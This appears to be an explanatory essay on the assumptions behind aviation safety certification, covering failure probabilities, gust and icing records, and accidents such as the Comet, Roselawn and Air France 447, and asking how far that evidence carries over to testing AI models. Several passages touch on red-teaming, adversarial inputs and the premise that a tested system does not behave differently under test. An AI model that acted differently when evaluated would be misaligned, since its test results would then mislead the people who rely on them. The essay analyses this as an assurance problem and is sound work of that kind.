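# What aviation safety evidence assumes about the world, and what remains of it for AI systems

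## What does the safety evidence for an airliner take for granted?

Type certification is the process by which an aviation authority, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), finds that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules. A successful applicant, usually the manufacturer, receives a type certificate, which approves the design of the aircraft and all its component parts. Mass-producing the aircraft requires a separate production certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), an outline for the public, divides the whole process into seven phases and lists separate duties for the applicant and the agency in each.

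Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*), the applicant for a type certificate must show that the aircraft meets the requirements in force on the date of application, plus any special conditions, which are extra rules the FAA writes for design features that existing rules do not cover. For instance, composite materials in the main structure of small aeroplanes needed special conditions in the 1980s, until the FAA added standards for them to the ordinary rules in 1993. The agency then examines the applicant's data and decides whether they prove compliance. In its type certification manual, *Order 8110.4C CHG 7* (2023), the FAA acknowledges that heavy workloads limit its staff to a small fraction of the work. It delegates many findings to designees, people with authority to approve data on its behalf, and keeps the decisions most critical to safety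 for itself.

The evidence comes in four main kinds. In analysis, engineers use theory to predict how the design will behave, through textbook formulas, computer models or structured assessments. In a ground test, they take measurements on a part or a whole aircraft, for example while dropping a landing gear or loading a structure repeatedly until it fatigues. In a flight test, pilots fly a built aircraft to collect measurements and judge how it handles. In an argument from similarity, engineers claim that a new design is close enough to an approved one for the old data to apply. The boundaries are not sharp. For example, the FAA counts computer simulation as analysis, whereas the British CAA's *Appendix A to AMC 21.A.15(b) Means of compliance codes* lists it under tests.

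All of this evidence depends on assumptions, and the FAA states some of them explicitly. Before a certification test, an inspection must confirm that the test article matches the design drawings, because nobody can determine whether flight data are valid if the article does not represent the design. If a helicopter maker reuses a part from an earlier model, the old data remain valid, but the maker must show again that they prove compliance in the new machine. The FAA approves the data an analysis produces, never the technique, so it keeps no list of approved formulas or computer codes. Even a well-established method may give an invalid result, and the reviewer has to check that the analysis does not violate "the assumptions of the problem".

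### The world as a premise

The clearest account of what that last phrase covers comes from software engineering. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) distinguished three kinds of statement that engineers tend to confuse. A requirement states what somebody wants to be true of the world. A specification states how the machine should behave at the point where it meets the world. The third kind, which links the two, states facts that hold whatever the machine does. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from a later paper by the same pair, calls such a fact "domain knowledge" or a "domain assumption". Both names fit, since the same statement can be either, depending on whether anyone has checked it.

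Write W for the facts about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The engineer's argument then has this form:

W and S together imply R.

Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never exceed payments. The controlling computer receives a signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. It receives no signal when a visitor actually gets in, so no program can meet the requirement on its own. The zoo must also rely on two assumptions about the turnstile: pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If both hold, the computer only has to prevent pushes from outnumbering coins. But if a child can crawl under the barrier, the first assumption is false and a visitor can enter without paying, even though the program contains no error and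 would pass any test of the program.

An autopilot that holds altitude has the same structure. Suppose the requirement is that the aeroplane stays within 100 feet of a chosen height above the sea. The autopilot senses air pressure rather than height, so its specification is to keep the pressure within a narrow band. The missing premise is that a given pressure always corresponds to the same height. Engineers could test this autopilot for a year, and correctly record that it never left its pressure band, without testing that premise.

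But the premise is false on most days, because pressure varies with the weather. Near sea level, pressure drops by about one hectopascal for every 27 feet of climb. If the aeroplane flies into a region where sea-level pressure is ten hectopascals lower, an autopilot that holds a constant pressure will take it down by about 270 feet while the altimeter shows no change. The conclusion is then false even though the evidence has no flaws.

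Pilots have long known that air pressure at a given height varies with the weather. At low levels, crews set their altimeters to the pressure that a nearby station reports. At cruising levels, all aircraft use one standard setting, so their altimeters share the same error and the aircraft keep their distance from one another. Aviation has therefore replaced the false assumption that pressure alone gives height with a weaker, true one that depends on a procedure: pressure corresponds to height once corrected for the reported weather, provided the reports are accurate and crews enter them. This was possible because meteorologists can measure how pressure varies.

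How often do real failures lie in W rather than in S? Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems, discuss where failures come from in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, the first of which is to describe the environment, including weather, aerodynamics, sensor faults and people. They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks the built system against its specification and safety requirements. They attribute the failures to validation, the step that checks whether the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, where nobody had dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. They give no count of accidents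 to support this claim, and they presumably mean failures of control systems rather than metal fatigue or pilot error. Even with that restriction, the claim suggests that checking a machine against its specification is the part of safety work that aviation does best.

### Five preconditions

Here, a precondition is a fact about the world that must hold for a piece of evidence to support its conclusion. The safety evidence for an airliner has many preconditions, but three matter most.

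The evidence assumes that physical laws stay the same. If a wing has not worn, it will bend as much under a given load over the Pacific in ten years as it does in a hangar today. If the laws changed, analysis and similarity would be worthless, since both apply old results to new cases.

The safety evidence for an airliner assumes that people have measured the natural environment. Gusts, ice and lightning obey physical laws, but engineers also need to know how severe they get and how often they occur, because the design envelope (the stated range of conditions in which a design must be safe) and the numerical safety targets depend on such records. When the probabilities of the relevant conditions can't be determined, the FAA asks for a different kind of evidence. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, exempts certain escape equipment and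 emergency lighting from the general rule that relates the probability of a failure to its severity, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probability of each scenario. For this equipment, the FAA asks for particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

Third, the evidence assumes that there is no adaptive attacker, meaning a person or program that studies a defence and chooses the next attempt accordingly. The strength of a gust does not depend on where the wing is weak. This independence lets an engineer multiply the frequency of a severe gust by the chance that a part has already failed. FAA guidance excludes sabotage from its definition of external events. A saboteur would break the independence by waiting for the part to fail before attacking.

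Two related assumptions also hold, at least for things made of metal and composite. First, the tested article does not behave differently because it is being tested. A wing cannot detect whether a load comes from a hydraulic jack or a gust, so equal loads have equal effects. Second, behaviour varies smoothly between tested points, so a structure that holds at one load and at a somewhat higher one will also hold at the loads in between.

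Smoothness has well-known exceptions, such as the abrupt stall of a wing or buckling of a panel. But engineers can use aerodynamics and mechanics to predict roughly where these jumps will occur, and test there. Ordinary software is a harder exception, because changing one digit in an input can send a program down an entirely different path. For software, engineers rely less on tests alone and more on reading the code. Bloomfield and Rushby say that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which they think is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

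Rueß and Burton (2022) give a different list in *Safe AI*. They argue that traditional safety engineering assumes a human operator who can take over, deterministic behaviour and a well-defined operating context, and that all three assumptions fail for systems that learn. Their running example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which must act faster than any driver could. The well-defined context is close to the measured environment above, but the human fallback is a choice about how to build aircraft rather than a fact about nature. Their list does not mention attackers. On smoothness, they write that even a small change of input leaves considerable uncertainty about what a neural network will do, and they cite attacks that fool an image classifier by altering a single pixel.

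Aviation states some of its preconditions openly. The FAA's guidance has one section on operational and environmental conditions and another on justifying assumptions, data sources and analytical techniques. The 2024 revision also implements an instruction from Congress that applicants clearly document certain failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them, which is an assumption about people. Other preconditions go unstated because no aeronautical engineer would think to doubt them. Someone who borrows the test plan, pass mark and independent finding for another field can easily leave the preconditions behind, because the procedure can be followed without them.

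### What the borrower would be testing

In the current debate, the field borrowing from aviation is artificial intelligence, which usually tests a model, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A prompt is the text or other input given to the model. A harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions, during a test or in use. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to estimate what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is the deliberate search, by people or other programs, for inputs that bring out harmful behaviour. An evaluation looks rather like a ground test. Red-teaming has no obvious counterpart among aviation's four kinds of evidence, as one would expect, because aviation's safety practice developed without an attacker who adapts.

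The argument has the same form for a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot must never give anyone working instructions for a poison, and it refuses all ten thousand prompts that testers try. To conclude that it meets the requirement, we must also assume that real users' prompts will resemble the testers' prompts, that the chatbot will respond to both alike, and that nobody will search for a working prompt the testers missed. These assumptions are claims about W, and more refusals of the same sort do not establish them.

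Bloomfield and Rushby identify two problems in making a safety argument for a general-purpose AI model. Developers build the model as a component for many applications, so they do not know the environment in which it will work, and the early steps of safety engineering fall to whoever builds the application. The lack of detailed understanding of how a learned model works also makes specification and verification difficult. Writing in December 2024, they found only weak forms of assurance, such as red-teaming, in the corporate and national safety frameworks they had examined.

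On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's to foster trust, but that more research and testing were still necessary. Her comments came after Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other AI companies had called for slower development and President Trump had rejected their calls. In the Straits Times report *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association argued that AI could make in much less time the progress that took aviation most of a century, because "we already know what the destination looks like". Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, said it was worth copying aviation's accident investigations, which seek causes rather than blame, and its rigorous testing of high-risk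 systems before they are deployed.

Investigators need records and cooperation, which governments can compel or negotiate, but they can find out what went wrong on a given day without any of the five preconditions. Testing before deployment needs those preconditions because it uses test results to draw conclusions about behaviour in use. Zhang's confidence seems reasonable for the institutions. For the tests, it depends on whether a model's test results support claims about its later behaviour in the way that a wing's do.

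## How do physics and weather records let a few tests stand for decades of flying?

The most direct way to show that an airliner is safe would be to fly it for a very long time and count the failures, which is how engineers measure ordinary reliability. But regulators require the worst failures to be so rare that any affordable test would probably end before one occurred, even if the design fell well short of the requirement.

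A failure condition is a harmful effect on the aeroplane or its occupants that results from one or more failures or errors. FAA guidance sorts these conditions into five classes by severity, and requires more severe conditions to be rarer.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
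| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects a failure condition to occur in the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type. The corresponding figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the Concorde programme of the 1960s. According to the FAA's history, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that design hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up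 every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airliner had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the figure in *System Design Analysis* (1982), its first guidance to attach numbers to such terms.

The target is a budget based on round estimates, but it is not unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) calculates that a system meeting it would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing even once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

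### The limits of testing

Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If engineers test for n hours without a failure, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3/n per hour.

Bringing this bound down to one in a billion requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

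In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA asked how long a laboratory would wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That failure rate is ten times stricter than the FAA's figure. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten.

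Repairing faults during testing doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs from a program had cut its chance of failing on a given input from 98% to less than 0.1%. They generously assumed that the improvement would continue at the same pace. Programmers would then have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about another 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in the test record of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's mean time to failure at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They plausibly suggested that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and removing each one improves reliability less.

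Even three billion hours would only support a claim about the conditions in which the hours were flown. An operational profile is how often a system meets each condition or input in use. If the test has a different profile, with fewer storms or easier inputs, the 3/n bound applies to the test and not to service. Littlewood and Strigini therefore required test cases to be statistically representative of use. They pointed out that the same computer operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others. They added that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another, because nobody could characterise the "stress" that an environment puts on a program.

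This limit is hard to get around for critical software. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* repeats that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but that the bound is not low enough for avionics. For a wing, by contrast, engineers can calculate the stress, which is a force per unit of area, even in weather the wing has never flown through.

### One airframe for the whole fleet

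US regulations define the limit load as the largest load expected in service. Section 25.303 sets a safety factor of 1.5, so the ultimate load is 1.5 times the limit load. Section 25.305 requires the structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. For a large airliner, the limit load in a pull-up manoeuvre is 2.5 times the load of level flight, so the wing must survive 3.75 times the level-flight load.

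To show this, a manufacturer usually takes one complete airframe that will never fly and fixes it in a rig. Hydraulic jacks bend the wings upwards in steps while gauges measure how far the metal or composite stretches. By itself, the result applies only to one wing on one day. To extend it to the fleet, engineers rely on two of the preconditions, that physical laws stay the same and that a jack and a gust of equal load have equal effects. They also assume that wings built from the same drawings and materials have nearly the same strength. Fatigue, corrosion and damage can weaken a wing over the years, so separate tests and inspections cover them.

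The 1.5 factor covers part of what this reasoning leaves out, such as small differences between copies or a load somewhat above the forecast. The FAA lists such margins among its principles of fail-safe design, as an allowance for "any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". But a margin only protects against errors of limited size. Making a structure 50% stronger would help little if gusts could be ten times stronger than any on record.

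The static test also checks a computer model. Engineers use the model to predict the strain at each gauge before the test, and if the measurements match, they have grounds to use it for the many combinations of load that no one will ever apply to a real airframe. The regulations allow analysis alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable. In 2006, the wing of the Airbus A380 test airframe broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, which in effect measured the model's error. Airbus then strengthened the wing and showed by analysis that the new version met the rule, without breaking a second airframe.

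Flight tests rely on physics in the same way. Hot air is thinner than cold air, so an aeroplane needs more speed to take off on a hot day, and no manufacturer can test at every airport in every season. Engineers correct their measurements to a standard atmosphere, an agreed model of the air with a temperature of 15 °C and a pressure of 1013.25 hectopascals at sea level. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρV²SC,

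where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed through it, S the wing area and C a coefficient that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the flow. At 35 °C and the same pressure, the density is about 6.5% lower than on the standard day. To get the same lift at the same angle, V² must rise by about 7% and V by about 3.4%. If an aeroplane lifts off at 150 knots on a standard day, it needs about 155 knots on the hot one.

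Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse. They can measure a take-off on a hot afternoon, convert the result to the standard day, and from there predict a take-off on a cold morning at a high airport. They also correct for engine thrust, weight and wind, and check some predictions with further flights. This assumes that the equation for lift and the relation between temperature, pressure and density stay the same from place to place.

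Flutter is a harder case because it can destroy an aeroplane in seconds. When a wing bends or twists, it changes the airflow around it, which in turn changes the force on the wing. At low speeds this interaction damps the vibration, but above some critical speed it can add energy to each cycle, and the vibration grows until something breaks.

Test crews therefore approach the maximum speed in steps. Engineers first calculate the critical speed and shake the aeroplane on the ground to find its natural frequencies. In flight, the crew hold a steady speed, disturb the structure with a sharp control movement or a vibrating device, and record how quickly the motion dies away. If each cycle removed 12% of the motion at 300 knots, 10% at 320 and 8% at 340, the engineers would predict about 6% at 360 and let the crew continue. If they then measured 2% at 360, they would stop the test.

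This procedure would be reckless if damping could vanish without warning between two speeds. Section 25.629, the rule on flutter, requires flight tests of a new design to show adequate damping at all speeds up to the highest demonstrated in flight, with no large and rapid loss of damping approaching that speed. The crew therefore have to check that damping changes smoothly as well as rely on it. The rule also requires the manufacturer to show that the design would be free of flutter at speeds 15% beyond its design dive speed. Manufacturers show this largely by calculation.

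Littlewood and Strigini rule out this stepwise approach for digital systems. These systems fail because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress, so a tester has nothing like airspeed to raise gradually.

### Turning weather into numbers

Engineers needed records to know how strong and how frequent gusts were. In the 1930s the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, began fitting airliners with instruments that scratched traces of acceleration and airspeed onto smoked glass.

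These instruments recorded how the aeroplane moved, and a light aeroplane moves more than a heavy one in the same gust. Engineers needed a way to take the aeroplane out of the record. The formula that US rules used for many years was

Δn = K·U·V·a / (498·W/S).

Here Δn is the extra acceleration in units of gravity, U the speed of the gust in feet per second, V the airspeed in knots, a the rate at which lift rises with the angle of the airflow, and W/S the weight in pounds carried by each square foot of wing. K accounts for the gust building up over some distance while the aeroplane begins to rise with it.

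If the recorder on an aeroplane with K = 0.8, V = 300, a = 5 and W/S = 100 shows a jolt of 1.2 g, the formula gives a vertical gust of about 50 feet per second. An engineer can then apply this gust to a new design with a wing loading of 150 and, if the other values stay the same, predict a jolt of 0.8 g. The weather records therefore also depend on the first precondition, stable physics, because without it nobody could transfer what one aeroplane experienced to another.

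With records from enough flights, engineers can count how often gusts of each size occur and choose a design value that aeroplanes will rarely meet. The current gust rule, section 25.341, uses a reference gust speed of 56 feet per second at sea level for aeroplanes at normal cruising speeds. This falls to 44 at 15,000 feet and continues to fall above that. Engineers have to consider gusts of various lengths, because the length that puts the most load on a wing can differ between designs. At the design dive speed the rule halves the gust speed, presumably because an aeroplane is seldom flying that fast when a severe gust arrives.

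The icing rules have a similar history. In the 1940s and early 1950s, NACA researchers flew through clouds to measure temperature, the amount of liquid water and the size of the drops. One method was to hold rotating cylinders of different widths in the airstream. Small drops tend to follow the air around a wide cylinder but strike a narrow one, so researchers could estimate drop size by comparing the ice on the cylinders. Regulators turned the measurements into Appendix C of the airworthiness rules, a set of charts that defines the icing conditions an airliner must handle. The charts cover typical drop diameters of 15 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre in layered clouds and up to 50 in heaped clouds, which hold more water over shorter distances. Regulators added Appendix O, which covers larger drops, only after a fatal accident in 1994.

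The FAA's 2024 guidance condenses much of this experience into a table of probabilities that applicants may use without further justification. These are its entries for the environment:

| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Icing within Appendix C | 1 |
| Icing within Appendix O | 10⁻² per flight hour |
| Icing worse than the aeroplane's approval covers | No accepted standard data |
| Specific icing conditions, such as the largest drops, within a given flight | No accepted standard data |
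| Headwind above 25 knots at take-off and landing | 10⁻² or 5 × 10⁻³ per flight, depending on the source |
| Tailwind above 10 knots, or crosswind above 20, at take-off and landing | 10⁻² or 3 × 10⁻³ per flight, depending on the source |
| Limit design gust and turbulence | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
| Air colder than −70 °C | No accepted standard data |

A probability of 1 means that the applicant must assume icing is present, even though not every flight meets ice. The FAA stated the principle in 1982. If an aeroplane is approved for an operating condition because it has equipment needed only in that condition, the applicant may take no credit for the condition not always being present. Otherwise the maker of an unreliable de-icing system could multiply the system's failure rate by the low probability of icing and get an acceptable number, but passengers who flew into ice would be no safer.

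Where the table has no accepted data, an applicant must justify using any value below 1. Missing knowledge therefore leads to the worst assumption, that the bad condition is certain. In a field with poor records, the applicant would have to design for every bad condition on that assumption, which would soon become very expensive.

Even in aviation, some of the accepted frequencies are rough. For the share of flights on which the crew will need a stall warning, the FAA lists both one in a hundred, an older value from in-service observation, and four in a million, from a 2017 study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The older value is 2,500 times higher, but it is also more cautious, so the disagreement does little harm here. The FAA has sponsored four such studies since 2002 to support and update its values.

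### Multiplying down to one in a billion

Suppose that an airliner has a system which moves the control surfaces to relieve the wing in a gust, and that a limit gust would be catastrophic while the system was out of action. In a one-hour flight, the system fails with probability 10⁻⁴. The table gives 10⁻⁵ for the gust. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹,

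which just meets the target. The 10⁻⁴ has to describe a combination of failures, for instance of two separate channels, because the FAA does not generally accept a design in which one failure and one environmental condition lead to catastrophe. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies 100 million hours in 30 years, the same calculation predicts about 1,000 limit gusts. The system would be out of action for one gust in 10,000, so one would expect a tenth of an accident.

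Multiplying the figures for the system and the weather reduces the evidence needed from three billion hours to 330,000. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 hours without a failure would support the figure for the system, and 300,000 hours of recorded flight without a limit gust would support the figure for the weather. If each bound has 95% confidence, their product holds with at least 90% confidence. But this calculation is valid only under further assumptions about the world.

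Most of the reduction in testing comes from treating the weather condition and the system failure as independent. Storms can bring gusts, lightning and ice together, and if the turbulence around a limit gust made the system fail one time in a hundred instead of one in 10,000, the combined probability would be 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. An attacker who could time the failure would raise it further. The FAA tells applicants to ensure that the condition and the failure are independent, or to account for any link between them. Applicants must also look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, leaking fluid or a maintenance mistake.

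Engineers try to make redundant hardware fail independently by putting the parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, isolating them electrically and shielding them from the surroundings. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults in parts arranged this way, though one that can't be proved or tested. They illustrate the difficulty with two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, they would coincide about once in ten billion hours. If they actually coincided once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no coincidence, and the engineers might conclude that the failures were independent.

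A short circuit in one box does not cause one in another, but separate teams of programmers can make the same mistake, so their programs do not necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and saw far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

The calculation also treats the failure rate as constant, although new parts often fail early and old ones wear out. The FAA tells applicants to use rates from the period between early failures and wear-out, and to set replacement times for parts whose failure rate changes within the life of the aeroplane. Much as with altimeter settings, the assumption holds only because people follow a procedure, in this case scheduled replacement.

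The calculation also assumes that the system is working when the flight begins. If it could instead fail at the same rate without anybody noticing, and mechanics checked it every 100 hours, it would be out of action about 0.5% of the time on average. The product would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the target, even though the system's failure rate and the weather had not changed. However, the simple product slightly overstates the risk by ignoring order, since a gust that arrives before the failure does no harm.

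The gust figure comes from past flights, so it holds for a new aeroplane only if the weather in the coming decades resembles that in the records and airlines keep flying in a similar way. Pilots steer around storms when they can, so gust records from airliners reflect both the atmosphere and the habits of crews. If crews took more risks, aeroplanes would meet limit gusts more often, even with no change in the weather.

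The FAA does not let an applicant rest the case on such a calculation. In 1982, it wrote that analysis was meant "to supplement, but not replace, the judgment" of its staff. Under its current guidance, meeting the 10⁻⁹ figure is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the applicant calculates that failure to be.

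In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden failure with a probability of 4 × 10⁻³ combines with a second failure at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, giving a combined probability of exactly 10⁻⁹. The design still does not comply, because the hidden failure exceeds a separate limit of one in a thousand. A low combined probability can no longer make up for a part that is quite likely to be broken already. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule change that set this limit, explains that inadequate standards for hidden failures had contributed to some accidents, incidents and service difficulties.

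Strigini gave a reason for such caution in a June 2025 workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. He said that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as regulators require are "so often wrong", and that human wickedness was not the problem. An honest engineer can multiply two well-measured numbers and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred if the events are linked or the records leave out the kind of weather that matters.

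## What happened when aviation was wrong about nature?

Aircraft designers and regulators have never fully known what conditions aircraft would meet. Regulators have approved airliners on evidence that overestimated how long metal would last, or that left out a kind of ice found in ordinary clouds. They corrected these mistakes only after people had died.

### The Comet's test cabin

The British de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner. It flew much higher than its propeller-driven rivals, so its cabin had to withstand an unusually large pressure difference. Every flight stretched the fuselage and let it relax again. Metal that easily carries a load once can crack when the same load is applied and removed thousands of times, which engineers call fatigue. They had known about fatigue since train axles began to break in the nineteenth century, but British rules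 for cabins mainly required strength under a single load. De Havilland reasoned that a cabin able to survive twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service.

In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba and 35 people died. The airline modified its fleet and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the Comet's approval. The first aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the second about 900. Investigators at Farnborough put a complete Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin split at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, counting the 1,230 or so that the aircraft had made before the test.

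De Havilland had run a fatigue test too. In 1953 a section of cabin survived about 18,000 pressurisations, 14 times as many as the aircraft lost near Elba had undergone. But engineers had already used the same section for strength tests at up to twice the working pressure. Those tests had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, and when the pressure came off, the surrounding metal compressed it. The leftover compression cancelled part of the tension in every later cycle and delayed the cracks. No Comet in airline service had been through such high pressures.

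Earlier tests can have lasting effects on a structure, even though it cannot detect that it is being tested. An inspector comparing the test section with the drawings would have found nothing wrong.

The public inquiry reported in February 1955, and a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. In 1956, US rules began to let manufacturers show either that a structure would outlast its planned life without fatigue failure or that it would still hold after one of its parts had failed. From 1978 the FAA generally required engineers to assume that cracks would appear and to show that inspectors would find them in time. That rule guards against a wrong estimate of fatigue life as well as against fatigue.

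### Ice outside the charts

On 31 October 1994 an American Eagle ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, circled for about half an hour near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. It was flying through freezing drizzle, whose drops stay liquid below 0 °C and freeze when they hit something. The ATR 72 met the icing rules, but the Appendix C charts in those rules covered only drops far smaller than those in drizzle.

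Small drops freeze near the front edge of a wing, where the ATR had rubber boots that inflated to crack the ice off. Larger drizzle drops strike further back or run back before they freeze, and on this flight they left a ridge of ice behind the boots. When the crew retracted the flaps, the wing met the air at a steeper angle. The airflow separated from the wing behind the ridge and pulled an aileron, one of the hinged surfaces that roll the aeroplane, towards the end of its travel. The aeroplane rolled over and crashed, killing all 68 people aboard.

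Meteorologists had known about freezing drizzle for decades. In 1981 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, had asked the FAA to review its icing criteria and extend them as necessary to freezing rain and to mixtures of droplets and ice crystals. Smaller ATRs had also rolled unexpectedly in icing conditions several times since the late 1980s. The NTSB's 1996 report partly blamed ATR for not passing on what it had learned from those incidents.

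The FAA barred ATRs from known icing in December 1994, and ATR fitted wider boots the next year. Before the FAA could write a general rule, researchers had to fly through freezing drizzle and measure it, much as NACA had measured ordinary icing cloud in the 1940s. The FAA published Appendix O in November 2014, twenty years after the crash. The agency accepted a figure of one encounter per hundred flight hours, which means an aeroplane flying 2,000 hours a year would meet such ice about 20 times. The missing condition was therefore fairly common, at least compared with the limit gust.

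The same rule change covered ice crystals, which had contributed to a worse accident. A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which the aircraft's computers use to calculate its speed. Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* lists volcanic ash and wasps' nests among the things that can block a probe, but ice is the most common. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The French investigation authority, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots made control inputs that led to a stall, and less than four and a half minutes later the aeroplane hit the sea. All 228 people aboard died.

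The rules for pitot probes described clouds of supercooled water. FlightGlobal gives the limits as 22,000 feet and −30 °C for continuous cloud, and 30,000 feet and −40 °C for intermittent cloud. BEA found that most of the reported losses of airspeed readings at cruising height happened outside these limits. Ice crystals also behave differently from water drops. They bounce off the outside of the probe and leave no visible frost, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA report, but they can enter the tube. If more crystals enter than the probe's heater can melt, they block the tube.

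BEA thought that even the size of crystals in high cloud was poorly known. In a recommendation on record with Australia's investigators, the ATSB, it asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to first determine what high clouds contain, then change the certification criteria. Within about three months of the crash, and without waiting for this research, EASA ordered airlines to replace the type of probe fitted to the lost aircraft. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, EASA had known of probe icing events before the accident and decided against making the change mandatory. The general American rule came five and a half years after the crash, and 33 years after the NTSB had first raised the issue of mixtures of drops and crystals.

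Better knowledge of clouds might not have been enough to save the flight. The crew did not connect the lost speed readings with the procedure for that fault, and never diagnosed the stall. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, BEA director Jean-Paul Troadec said the accident began with the ice crystals but resulted above all from the crew's loss of situation awareness. A Paris appeal court took a different view of responsibility in May 2026, convicting Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* reports that the court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and Air France for not training pilots for it. On either account, the aircraft's safety depended on the icing charts and on an expectation about what pilots would do without reliable speed readings.

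### A software update and a flipped bit

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) that help control pitch and roll. According to the preliminary notice in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the drop lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to the other.

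Four weeks later Airbus warned airlines that ELACs running a recent software version, L104, were vulnerable "in case of exposure to solar flares" (quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*). In the worst case, the fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the structure. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, and the FAA issued a similar directive. Airbus estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most only had to return to the previous software, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

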